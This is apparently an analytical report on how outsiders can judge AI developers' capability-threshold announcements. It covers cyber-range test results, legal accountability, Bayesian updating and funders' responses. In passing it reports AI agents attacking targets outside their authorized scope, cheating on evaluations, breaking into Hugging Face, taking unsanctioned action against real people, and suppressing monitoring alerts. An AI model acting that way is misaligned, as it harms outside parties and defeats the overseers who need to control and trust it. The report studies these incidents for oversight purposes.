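| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. If the model's true success rate were below about 76%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in eleven runs out of eleven.

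This is the best outside evidence so far for OpenAI's Critical designation. It addresses the second condition for that tier, carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish, which OpenAI's own tests in September mostly didn't cover. In Zero Energy, the models got only an objective and had to work out new techniques themselves. The test also distinguishes Critical from High, which the confirmed software flaws couldn't do, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, failed every time.

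The evidence still falls short of "from start to finish". A setup error gave the models more access to the internal network than AISI had intended, so they skipped part of the break-in. Automated protection was running on the machines, but no security team was watching, and AISI had turned off one Windows defense for technical reasons. AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises on cyber defense, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

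AISI's results fit less well with OpenAI's statements about how Astra behaves. OpenAI wrote in September that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope, and that it got about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of 54,000 internal coding tasks. Before Astra's release, AISI gave it a cyber evaluation in a fully simulated environment and watched for attacks on targets outside the exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked such targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

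Both findings can be true. OpenAI looked at coding work, while AISI looked at a hacking exercise with the cyber filters off. In that exercise, a more capable model may also continue an attack that a weaker one would abandon. But a reader with only OpenAI's account would have expected the opposite result in AISI's test. On September 9, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

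### Who lets the evaluators in

AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. An evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model early or without safeguards, and the developer can decline. Evaluators can test an open-weight model without permission, as AISI and its American counterpart did with the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026.

Outside results also tend to arrive after the decisions they could have influenced. AISI tested Astra's behavior before release but published its results 25 days after release, on September 28. The Zero Energy results came out almost three months after OpenAI designated and released the model. METR started its review of the February risk report on March 6 and published on May 8. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review didn't cover.

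Evaluators also have reasons to stay on good terms with developers. METR's *Featured Research* page acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, which let it use their models for free. An evaluator whose findings annoy a company might not be invited back. The record so far is somewhat reassuring. METR criticized Anthropic's evidence in May, and Anthropic still let it conduct a deeper investigation in August. OpenAI published Irregular's finding that Astra had not beaten any fully hardened target. But outsiders see only the reviews that took place, so they can't know how many a company turned down.

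Companies could also use powers they already have. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report.

The evaluators also make mistakes, as the setup error in Zero Energy showed. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone needs to read how a model got a high score. AISI later disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. One of the models involved was Anthropic's Mythos 5. Outside testing of dangerous models therefore carries some of the same risks as testing by the developers.

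Embedded evaluators, independent people who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff, could ease the problems of timing and access. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in his September essay, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic had done something similar before. According to its June progress report, METR (2026) had a researcher work inside the company for weeks, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors its AI agents. METR's later investigation of Anthropic's pace of research came even closer to embedded evaluation.

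However, METR began that investigation a month before Amodei's promise and finished it on October 29, so it doesn't fulfill the promise. Outsiders should treat each pledge as only a pledge until the company that made it names its evaluators and publishes their terms. The most important term is whether evaluators can publish a warning without the company's consent, because even an evaluator with full access helps the company more than the public if it needs permission to speak. It also matters who can remove the evaluators, and whether they would see a stronger model before staff start using it for research, which would let them check Anthropic's 14-day waiting period.

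### What the law punishes

A developer can mislead the public by making a false announcement, such as claiming safeguards it doesn't have, or by keeping quiet when it knows a model has crossed a threshold. Most of the laws deal better with false announcements.

| Legal check | False announcement | False silence |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, unless reasonable and in good faith | Partly, through required reports |
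| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Partly, through required reports |
| Illinois's audit duty | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| EU AI Act | Only in information given to regulators | Yes, if regulators ask |
| US securities law | Yes, if it misleads investors | Sometimes |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Yes, if the state wins | Perhaps |

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) forbids developers of the most powerful models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. As written, the law covers exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurances. But it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it would be very hard to prove that a company that wrote "we cannot rule it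 out" could in fact rule it out.

The act deals with silence indirectly. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which the public can't read. A company that skipped either would break the law. The act also protects employees who report a serious danger, which may do more to prevent silence than its fines, which are small for a company with billions in revenue.

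New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it didn't apply to any of the 2026 announcements. The amended act resembles California's law, with penalties for false statements and for failing to report, but its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents is shorter than California's. A company can cross a threshold without anything going wrong, though, in which case there is no incident to report.

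Under an audit duty like the one in Illinois, an auditor who compares a company's practice with its framework could have found a gap like Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic. The duty makes false statements and misleading omissions easier to discover. It doesn't punish them, but other laws can then apply. Its value will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on how much of the audit the public can read.

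Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and run its own evaluations. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose these fines for incorrect or misleading answers to its requests, and for refusing access to a model. Of these checks, the EU's powers are the strongest against developers withholding information, but only when the Commission knows enough to ask for it. A company that misled the public but answered the Commission truthfully would not face the fine for misleading answers.

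Securities law is designed to protect investors and benefits the public only incidentally. Since its share sale, Anthropic has been liable for untrue statements of important facts in its registration documents and for omitting facts that the rules required it to include. Outside share offerings, American law gives companies more room to stay silent. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main antifraud rule, though a half-truth can. A listed developer would therefore be in trouble if it wrote "we have not reached the threshold" while its own data showed otherwise, but might not be if it never mentioned the threshold. Forecasts usually get special protection, but the statute excludes those made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic's determination of November 10 rested on expectations and appeared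 in an offering document, so it had less legal protection than the same sentence would have had in a later quarterly report.

No company has yet faced a court judgment over a threshold announcement. The closest case is California's suit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. The suit concerns the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and no court has tested its claims. According to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that this created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports the state's claim that OpenAI had assured the public its experimental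 tests were under strict controls and constant oversight.

The suit is about what OpenAI said about its safeguards and doesn't depend on whether Astra deserved its tier. If the state wins on the fraud claim, a developer could be liable for announcing protections that don't work as described. The nuisance claim concerns conduct, so it could succeed even if OpenAI had said nothing. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. That could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

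Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A company watching this case might conclude that it is safer to publish less. A court can counter that by ordering a company to hand over records that no evaluator's contract covers. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information". If the judge agrees, outsiders may learn more about OpenAI's testing from the lawsuit than from the company's announcements.

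## How far an announcement should change an outsider's estimate

Lawsuits and evaluators' reports take months, but most readers have to decide what to believe when the announcement comes out. They usually already have a rough estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous. They can use Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, to work out how much new evidence should change that estimate.

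### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 30% is the same as odds of 3 to 7, or 3/7. The rule is

odds after the announcement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the developer would make this announcement if the model had the capability, divided by the probability that it would do so if the model lacked the capability. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the announcement should not change the reader's estimate.

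Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. That figure and the announcement probabilities below illustrate the rule and are not estimates of any company's record.

The developer then makes a demonstrated designation. Suppose it would do so with probability 0.9 if the model had the capability, and would do so by mistake with probability 0.05 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.05, or 18. Multiplying the prior odds of 3/7 by 18 gives odds of about 7.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 89%.

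If the developer also gains publicity or influence from a crossing, it might be readier to announce one on thin evidence. If this raises the probability of a false announcement from 0.05 to 0.3, the ratio falls to 3, and the reader should be only about 56% confident. The probability of a true announcement matters much less here. If the developer were instead certain to announce a real crossing, the reader's confidence would rise only from 89% to 90%. Readers would therefore learn more by asking how often a company would make the same announcement about a harmless model than by asking the more usual question of whether it would speak up about a dangerous one.

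A developer that follows a precautionary rule, designating a model whenever the probability of a crossing is above a low p*, will often announce crossings for models that lack the capability. Suppose it makes an announcement with probability 0.95 if the capability is present and 0.5 if it is absent. The likelihood ratio is then 1.9, which raises a reader's estimate from 30% to about 45%. The reader should still think the model probably lacks the capability.

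### What silence is worth

The same rule applies when a developer tests a model and makes no announcement. Under the precautionary rule, the developer stays silent with probability 0.05 if the capability is present and 0.5 if it is absent. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.1, so the reader's estimate falls from 30% to about 4%.

Silence can be much less reassuring when the developer waits for proof before announcing. In a field such as biology, where proof is hard to get, a developer might be able to demonstrate a real capability only 40% of the time. If its chance of a false announcement is still 5%, an announcement raises the reader's estimate to 77%, but silence leaves it at 21%. Under the precautionary rule, the figures were 45% and 4%. Precaution therefore makes an announcement less informative and silence more informative. It is less useful in a field with good tests. If the developer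 can demonstrate a real capability 90% of the time, silence already lowers the estimate to 4% when it waits for proof, so precaution weakens the announcement without making silence much more reassuring.

These estimates assume that the developer follows its rule. Suppose it suppresses half of the announcements that the precautionary rule requires, whether or not the model is dangerous. The probability of silence is then 0.525 if the capability is present and 0.75 if it is absent, so silence lowers the reader's estimate only from 30% to about 23%. If the developer suppresses half of the announcements about dangerous models and none of the others, silence raises the estimate slightly, to 31%. Even-handed suppression doesn't change how much an announcement should shift the estimate, because halving both probabilities of an announcement leaves their ratio the same.

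### News the reader already expected

Bayes' rule also limits how much an expected announcement can change an estimate:

estimate after the announcement ≤ estimate before it / probability the reader gave to the announcement

If a reader was 90% sure that an announcement was coming, it can raise their estimate that the model has the capability from 30% to 33% at most. This limit applies only to the fact of the announcement, and test results published with it can move the estimate further. Suppose a developer has already decided to protect its next top model, as Anthropic had before it released Claude Opus 4, and would announce with probability 0.95 if the model had the capability and 0.88 if it didn't. The announcement then raises the reader's estimate from 30% to 32%. If no announcement comes, the estimate should fall to 15%.

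Anyone who had been paying attention would have expected Anthropic's automated-research determination of November 10. The company had warned investors on November 2 that it might imminently meet the threshold, and METR had published its findings on November 5. Most forecasters who changed their minds did so because of METR's findings. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years, four days before the determination. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

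Mowshowitz was less impressed, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* he asks why anyone needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. One answer is that some readers had discounted those statements as self-interested. In the example above, the estimate was 89% for a reader who trusted the developer and 56% for one who suspected it of self-interest. If an outside evaluator with a one in ten chance of error then confirms the claim, the likelihood ratio is 9, and the estimates rise to 99% and 92%. The suspicious reader's estimate rises 36 points and the trusting reader's rises 10, and both have applied the rule correctly.

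Surprising news can justify much larger changes. According to Mowshowitz, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had given benchmark trends only about a 4% chance of accelerating as they did. A hypothesis that predicted the acceleration could therefore become up to 25 times as probable (1/0.04).

The date of a crossing can be informative even when everyone expects the crossing eventually. Suppose a reader gives equal odds to fast progress, in which a crossing has a 40% chance of coming in any year that hasn't already had one, and slow progress, in which the chance is 10%. The crossing will come eventually in both cases, so only its timing can distinguish them. If it comes in the first year, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the reader should be 80% confident that progress is fast. If it comes in the fourth year, the reader should be only about 54% confident, because each year without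 a crossing was evidence of slow progress. Someone who had expected Anthropic's determination in 2029 should therefore have changed their forecasts in November 2026, even if they never doubted that it would come.

### Models that nobody outside has used

Most announcements are about a model that the public can use or soon will, but the developer may have stronger ones, as Anthropic did when METR examined it. Silence about a released model is therefore weak reassurance about the developer's best model. Suppose the reader who inferred from silence that there was only a 4% chance of a crossing also thinks that each newer model has a one in five chance of crossing the threshold if the one before it didn't. The chance that at least one model has crossed is then 23% with one newer model inside the company, 39% with two, and 51% with three.

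If a released model has crossed a threshold, its successors inside the company probably have too, since developers rarely train new flagship models to be weaker. A finding that the released model has not crossed is less informative about its successors, which still might have.

The lag between training and release matters more as progress speeds up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 two to three months after it finished training Model 3, the internal model that Mowshowitz thinks Mythos 5.2 came from. At about twice the old pace, that is four to six months of progress at the old rate. Customers also can't use a model the way its developer does. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing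 power as outsiders. That figure is offhand, but even if the factor were ten, an outsider unimpressed by the public model would have learned little about what it can do for the company's researchers.

### When a second developer makes the same announcement

A reader can multiply the likelihood ratios of two announcements only if the announcements are independent. Suppose the question is whether the current generation of leading models has a capability, the reader again starts at 30%, and two developers each make a precautionary designation with a ratio of 1.9. If the two designations were independent, the combined ratio would be 3.6 and the estimate would rise to 61%.

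But developers often make the same mistakes. They use similar question sets, which become too easy at about the same time, and they hire some of the same outside testers. The second developer has also read the first one's announcement, and might look careless if it didn't follow. Suppose that once one developer has announced, the other does so with probability 0.97 if the capability is present and 0.8 if it is absent. The second announcement then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, which raises the estimate from 45% to 50%. If the second developer just copied the first, the estimate would stay at 45%. OpenAI's precautionary designation of ChatGPT agent came two months after Anthropic's for Opus 4 and used similar words, so it should have counted for less than independent evidence.

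The same similarity means that one developer's announcement can be evidence about its rivals' models. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, judged in a forum post that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to cross the ASL-3 threshold and had much worse protections. If Greenblatt was right, a reader who became more worried about Opus 4 in May 2025 should have become almost as worried about the other two. The lack of such an announcement from OpenAI or Google was mostly evidence about their rules.

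Test results are more independent of each other when they come from different methods. OpenAI's lab tests of GPT-6 Astra and the British government's test on a simulated network could each have been wrong, but probably not for the same reason. Astra's eleven successes on that network are less independent of each other, because the setup error that gave the models extra access could have helped in every run.

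Readers can also count the same evidence twice within a single announcement. A reader who has already raised an estimate because of the test results in a system card shouldn't raise it again because of the label, unless the label reflects unpublished tests.

Experts who react to an announcement may all be relying on the same report. If ten of them read it and become worried, that is evidence that the report is persuasive, but it doesn't amount to ten separate findings that the report is right. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects alarmed statements from several prominent people and describes METR's report as the most influential new evidence behind the change in mood. Lifland and his colleagues also named the report as their biggest single source.

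### A fourfold gain that Greenblatt didn't believe

In April 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that a staff survey had found a fourfold gain in productivity. Greenblatt responded with a Redwood Research post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that separates how much he would change his forecasts if the claim were true from how much he believed it, two questions that readers usually treat as one.

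If he believed it, he would shorten his forecasts a great deal. His median forecast for AI that could take over the programming at an AI company would fall from four years to about 1.3, and his median for AI that matches human researchers would fall from five years to about 2.5. Most of the change would come from learning that the models were already closer to those milestones than he had thought.

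He took the claim to mean that AI helped as much as if every employee did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. To translate this into overall progress, he used a simple formula:

research pace = (staff speed)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If staff work 4 times as fast and computing power stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better methods and one third to larger training runs, which staff speed doesn't affect. Overall progress would then be 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times the old pace. That is close to the doubling in Anthropic's automated-research threshold. Greenblatt calculated that staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast to reach that doubling.

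But Greenblatt thought a fourfold speedup very unlikely and guessed 1.55 times, which by the same formula makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey or what it meant by productivity, and the answer depends heavily on that meaning. An employee who would need four times as long to do last week's tasks without AI may not be four times as useful, because some of those tasks are only worth doing when AI makes them quick. Greenblatt also believed that the Anthropic employees who had thought hardest about the question would say something closer to 1.5. Mythos Preview wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't try it.

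Staff who had just received a powerful new tool would probably have reported a large gain whether the true figure was 4x or 1.55x. Suppose they would have answered "four" with probability 0.5 if the gain was 4x and 0.2 if it was 1.55x. Their answer is then 2.5 times as likely if the gain was 4x, so a reader who started with a 5% chance of a 4x gain should have raised it to about 12%. That would justify changing a forecast by a few months, whereas believing the claim outright would change it by years.

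Greenblatt later revised his view. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that after METR's November findings he said he had been seriously wrong about how much AI would speed up research this year. It adds that he called the report a big update towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within one to two years. He had already raised his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%, in another 2026 post, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

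His April formula is compatible with METR's finding. By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting a twelvefold gain. If they were still overstating it by as much as he thought they were in April, the true speedup was about 4.7-fold. His formula then gives an overall pace of about 1.9 times the old one, which is also what METR measured. The match is partly luck, because METR averaged over a year and the twelvefold figure is for one month. But it suggests that he discounted the survey by a reasonable amount and underestimated how quickly the gains would grow. Self-reports can show a trend even if they are always too high. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's researchers had put the median gain at twofold in February, so their answers rose sixfold in eight months.

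### How far a finding about research reaches

An announcement can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another that sounds similar. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, had largely confirmed METR's findings when he checked them against public data. But in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that people are concluding too much from them. AI that automates AI research might still lack the data it needs to match experts in other fields, and METR didn't study whether it would. Someone who, before November, expected progress to stall at that point had no reason to change their mind about that.

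In the example, suppose a reader thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by some date if models have the research capability, and no chance otherwise. If the reader thinks there is a 30% chance that models have the capability, the chance of superintelligence is 6%. A demonstrated designation that raises the 30% to 89% raises the chance of superintelligence to about 18%. That is three times as high, but the reader still thinks superintelligence is unlikely by that date, and the designation gives no reason to change the 20%. People who started with a higher figure than 20%, as the AI Futures Project did, will reasonably reach a more alarming conclusion from the same news.

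### What survives when nobody can measure the inputs

The method's weak point is that nobody knows the probabilities it uses. Developers have made few designations, and outsiders have seen only one clear case, Astra, in which a developer confirmed a crossing it had first called possible. Nobody can observe how often a company would have announced a crossing if its model had been harmless.

Redacted evidence makes the problem worse. Toby Ord, a philosopher, thinks Anthropic's public benchmark scores fit a pace of 1.4 as well as one of 2, because the first Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied, according to 80,000 Hours, that METR relied mainly on evidence the public can't see. But METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*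 (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider has to guess how much weight it deserves.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions from the previous 18 months and found that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic, while almost everyone else underestimated progress. A good rule of thumb would have been that anything the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18. This is some evidence against dismissing company forecasts as hype, but it covers a single period of fast progress, and a chief executive's prediction is a different kind of statement from a designation that a model has crossed a safety threshold.

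The practical response is to try a range of inputs and see which conclusions change. The table applies the example's likelihood ratios to three starting estimates.

| What the reader observes | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 10% | Starting at 30% | Starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated designation | 18 | 67% | 89% | 96% |
| The same, from a developer that gains by announcing | 3 | 25% | 56% | 82% |
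| Precautionary designation | 1.9 | 17% | 45% | 74% |
| Silence, if the developer follows its precautionary rule | 0.1 | 1% | 4% | 13% |
| Silence, if it suppresses half its announcements | 0.7 | 7% | 23% | 51% |

The starting estimate often matters as much as the announcement. A reader who started at 10% is only at 17% after a precautionary designation, still far below another reader who started at 60%.

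A precautionary designation can't be strong evidence that a model is dangerous. If a developer would announce one for at least half of harmless models, the likelihood ratio is at most 2, and a reader who starts at 30% can't go above 46%. Even if the developer would announce one for only 30% of harmless models, the limit is 59%.

A demonstrated designation is stronger evidence than a precautionary one across a wide range of assumptions. If the chance of announcing a real capability is anywhere from 0.6 to 1 and the chance of a false announcement is anywhere from 0.02 to 0.15, a reader who starts at 30% ends between 63% and 96%. Even the low end of that range is above the highest figure for a precautionary designation. This ranking fails only if the reader thinks the developer is quite likely to announce a capability that its tests didn't show, as in the table's second row.

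The limit on how far expected news can change an estimate also still applies, because it follows from Bayes' rule and doesn't depend on the likelihood ratio. To use it, the reader needs to know only how strongly they expected the announcement, which they can write down beforehand.

The reassurance that readers take from silence is the most fragile result. If a developer always follows its precautionary rule, a reader who starts at 30% should lower their estimate to 4% after hearing nothing. If the developer suppresses one in ten of the announcements the rule requires, the estimate should fall only to 10%, and if it suppresses a quarter, to 16%. Few outsiders could tell a developer that always follows its rule from one that breaks it a tenth of the time, so a reader who hears nothing should rarely lower their estimate all the way to 4%.

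## What outside organizations can do when an announcement comes

A foundation or a ministry can't decide what to do from an estimate of 45% or 89% alone. The decision also depends on what each possible response costs, how long it takes, and whether the organization can undo it. When an announcement comes, an outsider can carry out a plan it has already agreed to, discount the announcement because the developer profits from it, or check the claim.

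### Trigger, discount or verify

The trigger idea comes from writing on if-then commitments, in which a developer names a dangerous capability in advance and promises to have particular safeguards ready if a model turns out to have it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea with METR in 2023, explained it to a wider public in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The main attraction of such commitments is that someone who expects a dangerous capability next year and someone who never expects it can make the same promise, because the promise will require little more than some testing from the second person.

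Karnofsky's sample trigger for weapons is more precise than most developers' thresholds. The model would have to give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. That person has a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

His commitments mainly bind the developer, which runs the tests and owns the safeguards, but he expected governments and civil society groups to publish some of their own. The newsletter Transformer notes that the idea closely resembles a proposal for governments to decide in advance which policy would follow from which development. But an outside organization that uses a developer's designation as its trigger for action controls neither the test nor the label, so if the developer rewrites its framework, the trigger changes too.

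*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives another reason for doubt. It describes conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI behaving deceptively, and argues that models have since met or nearly met them. It calls for companies to pause as if they had promised to. The post suggests that people easily get used to things that would once have alarmed them, which is a reason to write the trigger down and name the person who must act on it. It doesn't show that written triggers fail, because nobody had committed to those conditions.

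Outsiders have reason to discount an announcement because the developer gains from it, and their own responses can increase that gain. In the earlier signaling example, a developer with a harmless model stayed quiet because announcing a crossing would have lost it 1 on needless safeguards and gained it only 0.4 in publicity. If governments and funders respond to every designation by buying defenders access to the designated model, and this adds 0.7 to the developer's gain, the total rises to 1.1. The developer with the harmless model then profits from announcing too, and outsiders can no longer tell from an announcement whether the model is dangerous. They can avoid this by choosing responses that don't enrich the developer, such as paying hospitals to patch their software.

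Discounting an announcement becomes a mistake when it leads readers to ignore it. In the earlier example, a reader who suspected the developer of self-interest still ended at 56%, which is high enough to justify a precaution that takes little money or effort.

People who favor verification argue that outsiders should respond to evidence, and that a label only summarizes evidence somebody else holds. METR's November reports changed more minds than Anthropic's determination did. The drawback is that verification takes time. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, that the company started the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. If METR had waited for the determination and the work had taken as long, its findings would have come out well into 2027.

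Few organizations can do what METR did, but any of them can write to the developer. After September 1, a useful letter to OpenAI would have asked how many hardened systems its experts tried. After November 10, one to Anthropic could have asked what pace it expects by the end of March. Outsiders can also follow up on dates the developer sets. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports Amodei saying that Anthropic would extend its pre-training delay if it isn't satisfied with progress on security by January, so they could ask the company in January what it found.

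An organization can treat the same announcement differently for different decisions. It can use the announcement as a trigger for steps that take fewer resources than arguing about the evidence, and verify the claim before taking more demanding steps. It should discount for the developer's interests when it makes its estimate, and not again when it decides what to do.

### Six questions, in order

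A reader with an hour can learn most of what an announcement contains by asking six questions. The table gives the answers for two of the announcements.

| Question | OpenAI, September 1: Astra is Critical | Anthropic, November 10: threshold met |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which threshold, in which version of the framework? | Cybersecurity, April 2025 text | Automated research, version 3.4 |
| 2. On which ground? | Demonstration | Expectation |
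| 3. What evidence is public? | Test scores and an account of two break-ins | One sentence, plus METR's redacted report |
| 4. Who checked it? | Irregular in part; the British government's testers three months later | METR, for the pace up to October |
| 5. What did it cost the developer? | Strongest functions withheld from most customers | Little that day beyond legal exposure |
| 6. What did it leave out? | Which condition Astra met; how many systems OpenAI tried | Which future models, how fast, by when |

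Asking the questions in this order saves work because the first two take minutes and can show that no further reading is needed. A funder of hospital security that sees "automated research" in the November determination can treat it as background. An organization whose trigger names a version of a framework has to check whether that version still applies.

What outsiders should look for next depends on the developer's reason for the designation. If the designation is precautionary, they should look for the test that could settle the matter and the date by which the developer will run it. If the developer says the capability has been demonstrated, they should check whether anyone else has confirmed the result, because a confirmed result is much stronger evidence than a claimed one. If the developer only expects the model to cross the threshold, they should look for a figure and a date, because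 without them nobody can show that the prediction was wrong.

The sixth question is the hardest because the reader has to notice what is missing. It helps to read the threshold's definition first, list the evidence that would satisfy it, and then compare that list with what the developer published.

After September 1, outsiders had two days before Astra's release began. An organization exposed from the moment of release should answer the first two questions and the fifth on the first day, decide on any steps that take little time or money, and leave the rest for the following week.

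### A foundation with two options

Suppose a foundation that funds hospital software security is considering two responses to an announcement about a model's cyberattack capability. It could make some of next year's patching grants early. This costs 1 unit, is worth 5 if the capability is real, and allows the foundation to return to its old schedule next year. Or it could close its other programs, lay off their staff and move everything into security. This costs 6, is worth 10 if the capability is real, and would take years to undo.

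If p is the foundation's estimated probability that the capability is real, the first option is worth taking when 5p is greater than 1, which means p is above 20%. The second is worth taking when 10p is greater than 6, which means p is above 60%. The estimates below come from the last section's example of a reader who started at 30%.

| Announcement | Estimate | Expected gain from bringing grants forward | Expected gain from moving everything |
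|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary designation | 45% | 1.25 | −1.5 |
| Demonstrated, by a developer that gains from announcing | 56% | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| Demonstrated | 89% | 3.45 | 2.9 |

The foundation should bring grants forward in all three cases and move everything only in the last. But it didn't need an announcement to bring grants forward, because its estimate was already 30%, and at 30% that step had an expected gain of 0.5. An organization waiting for a developer's announcement before taking a cheap, reversible step should ask why it hasn't already taken it.

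An outside check would help the foundation most at 56%, where moving everything is narrowly not worthwhile. Suppose an evaluator with a one in ten chance of error examines the claim, and the foundation moves only if the evaluator confirms it. The probability of confirmation is about 55%, and the foundation's expected gain rises from zero to about 1.75, so it should be willing to pay up to that much for the evaluation. The evaluation is worth about 1.3 at 45%. At 89% it is worth only about 0.24, because the foundation would probably move anyway.

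These results depend on the values of 5 and 10, which the foundation has to guess. If moving everything is worth 8 instead of 10, the required estimate rises from 60% to 75%. The foundation should settle its guesses before an announcement, so that the board's fear or excitement about the news doesn't influence them.

### Organizations that need a year

The foundation can bring grants forward in a week, but a government that has to recruit a testing team, or a nonprofit that has to build a secure laboratory, may need a year. A designation won't give them that much notice. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it. Starting when a model reached the tier below would also have been too late. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and placed Astra in the Critical tier in September, so a team that started hiring in February and needed twelve months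 would have been five months short.

Developers also start preparing before they announce that a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment piece, published eight months before Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections, quotes the company as saying that its safety and security teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding weaknesses in its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The deadline was January 2027, and the company finished on October 6, 2026. This took seven and a half months, even though the company had billions in revenue and the staff already in place.

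An organization that needs a long time to prepare needs a trigger that comes earlier by at least that much time. Karnofsky describes the same adjustment for developers, who can leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that a capability is near. For an outsider, the earlier sign might be a Google DeepMind alert, a lower tier at another developer, or a result from a government tester. An outside test also has the advantage that no developer chooses its date.

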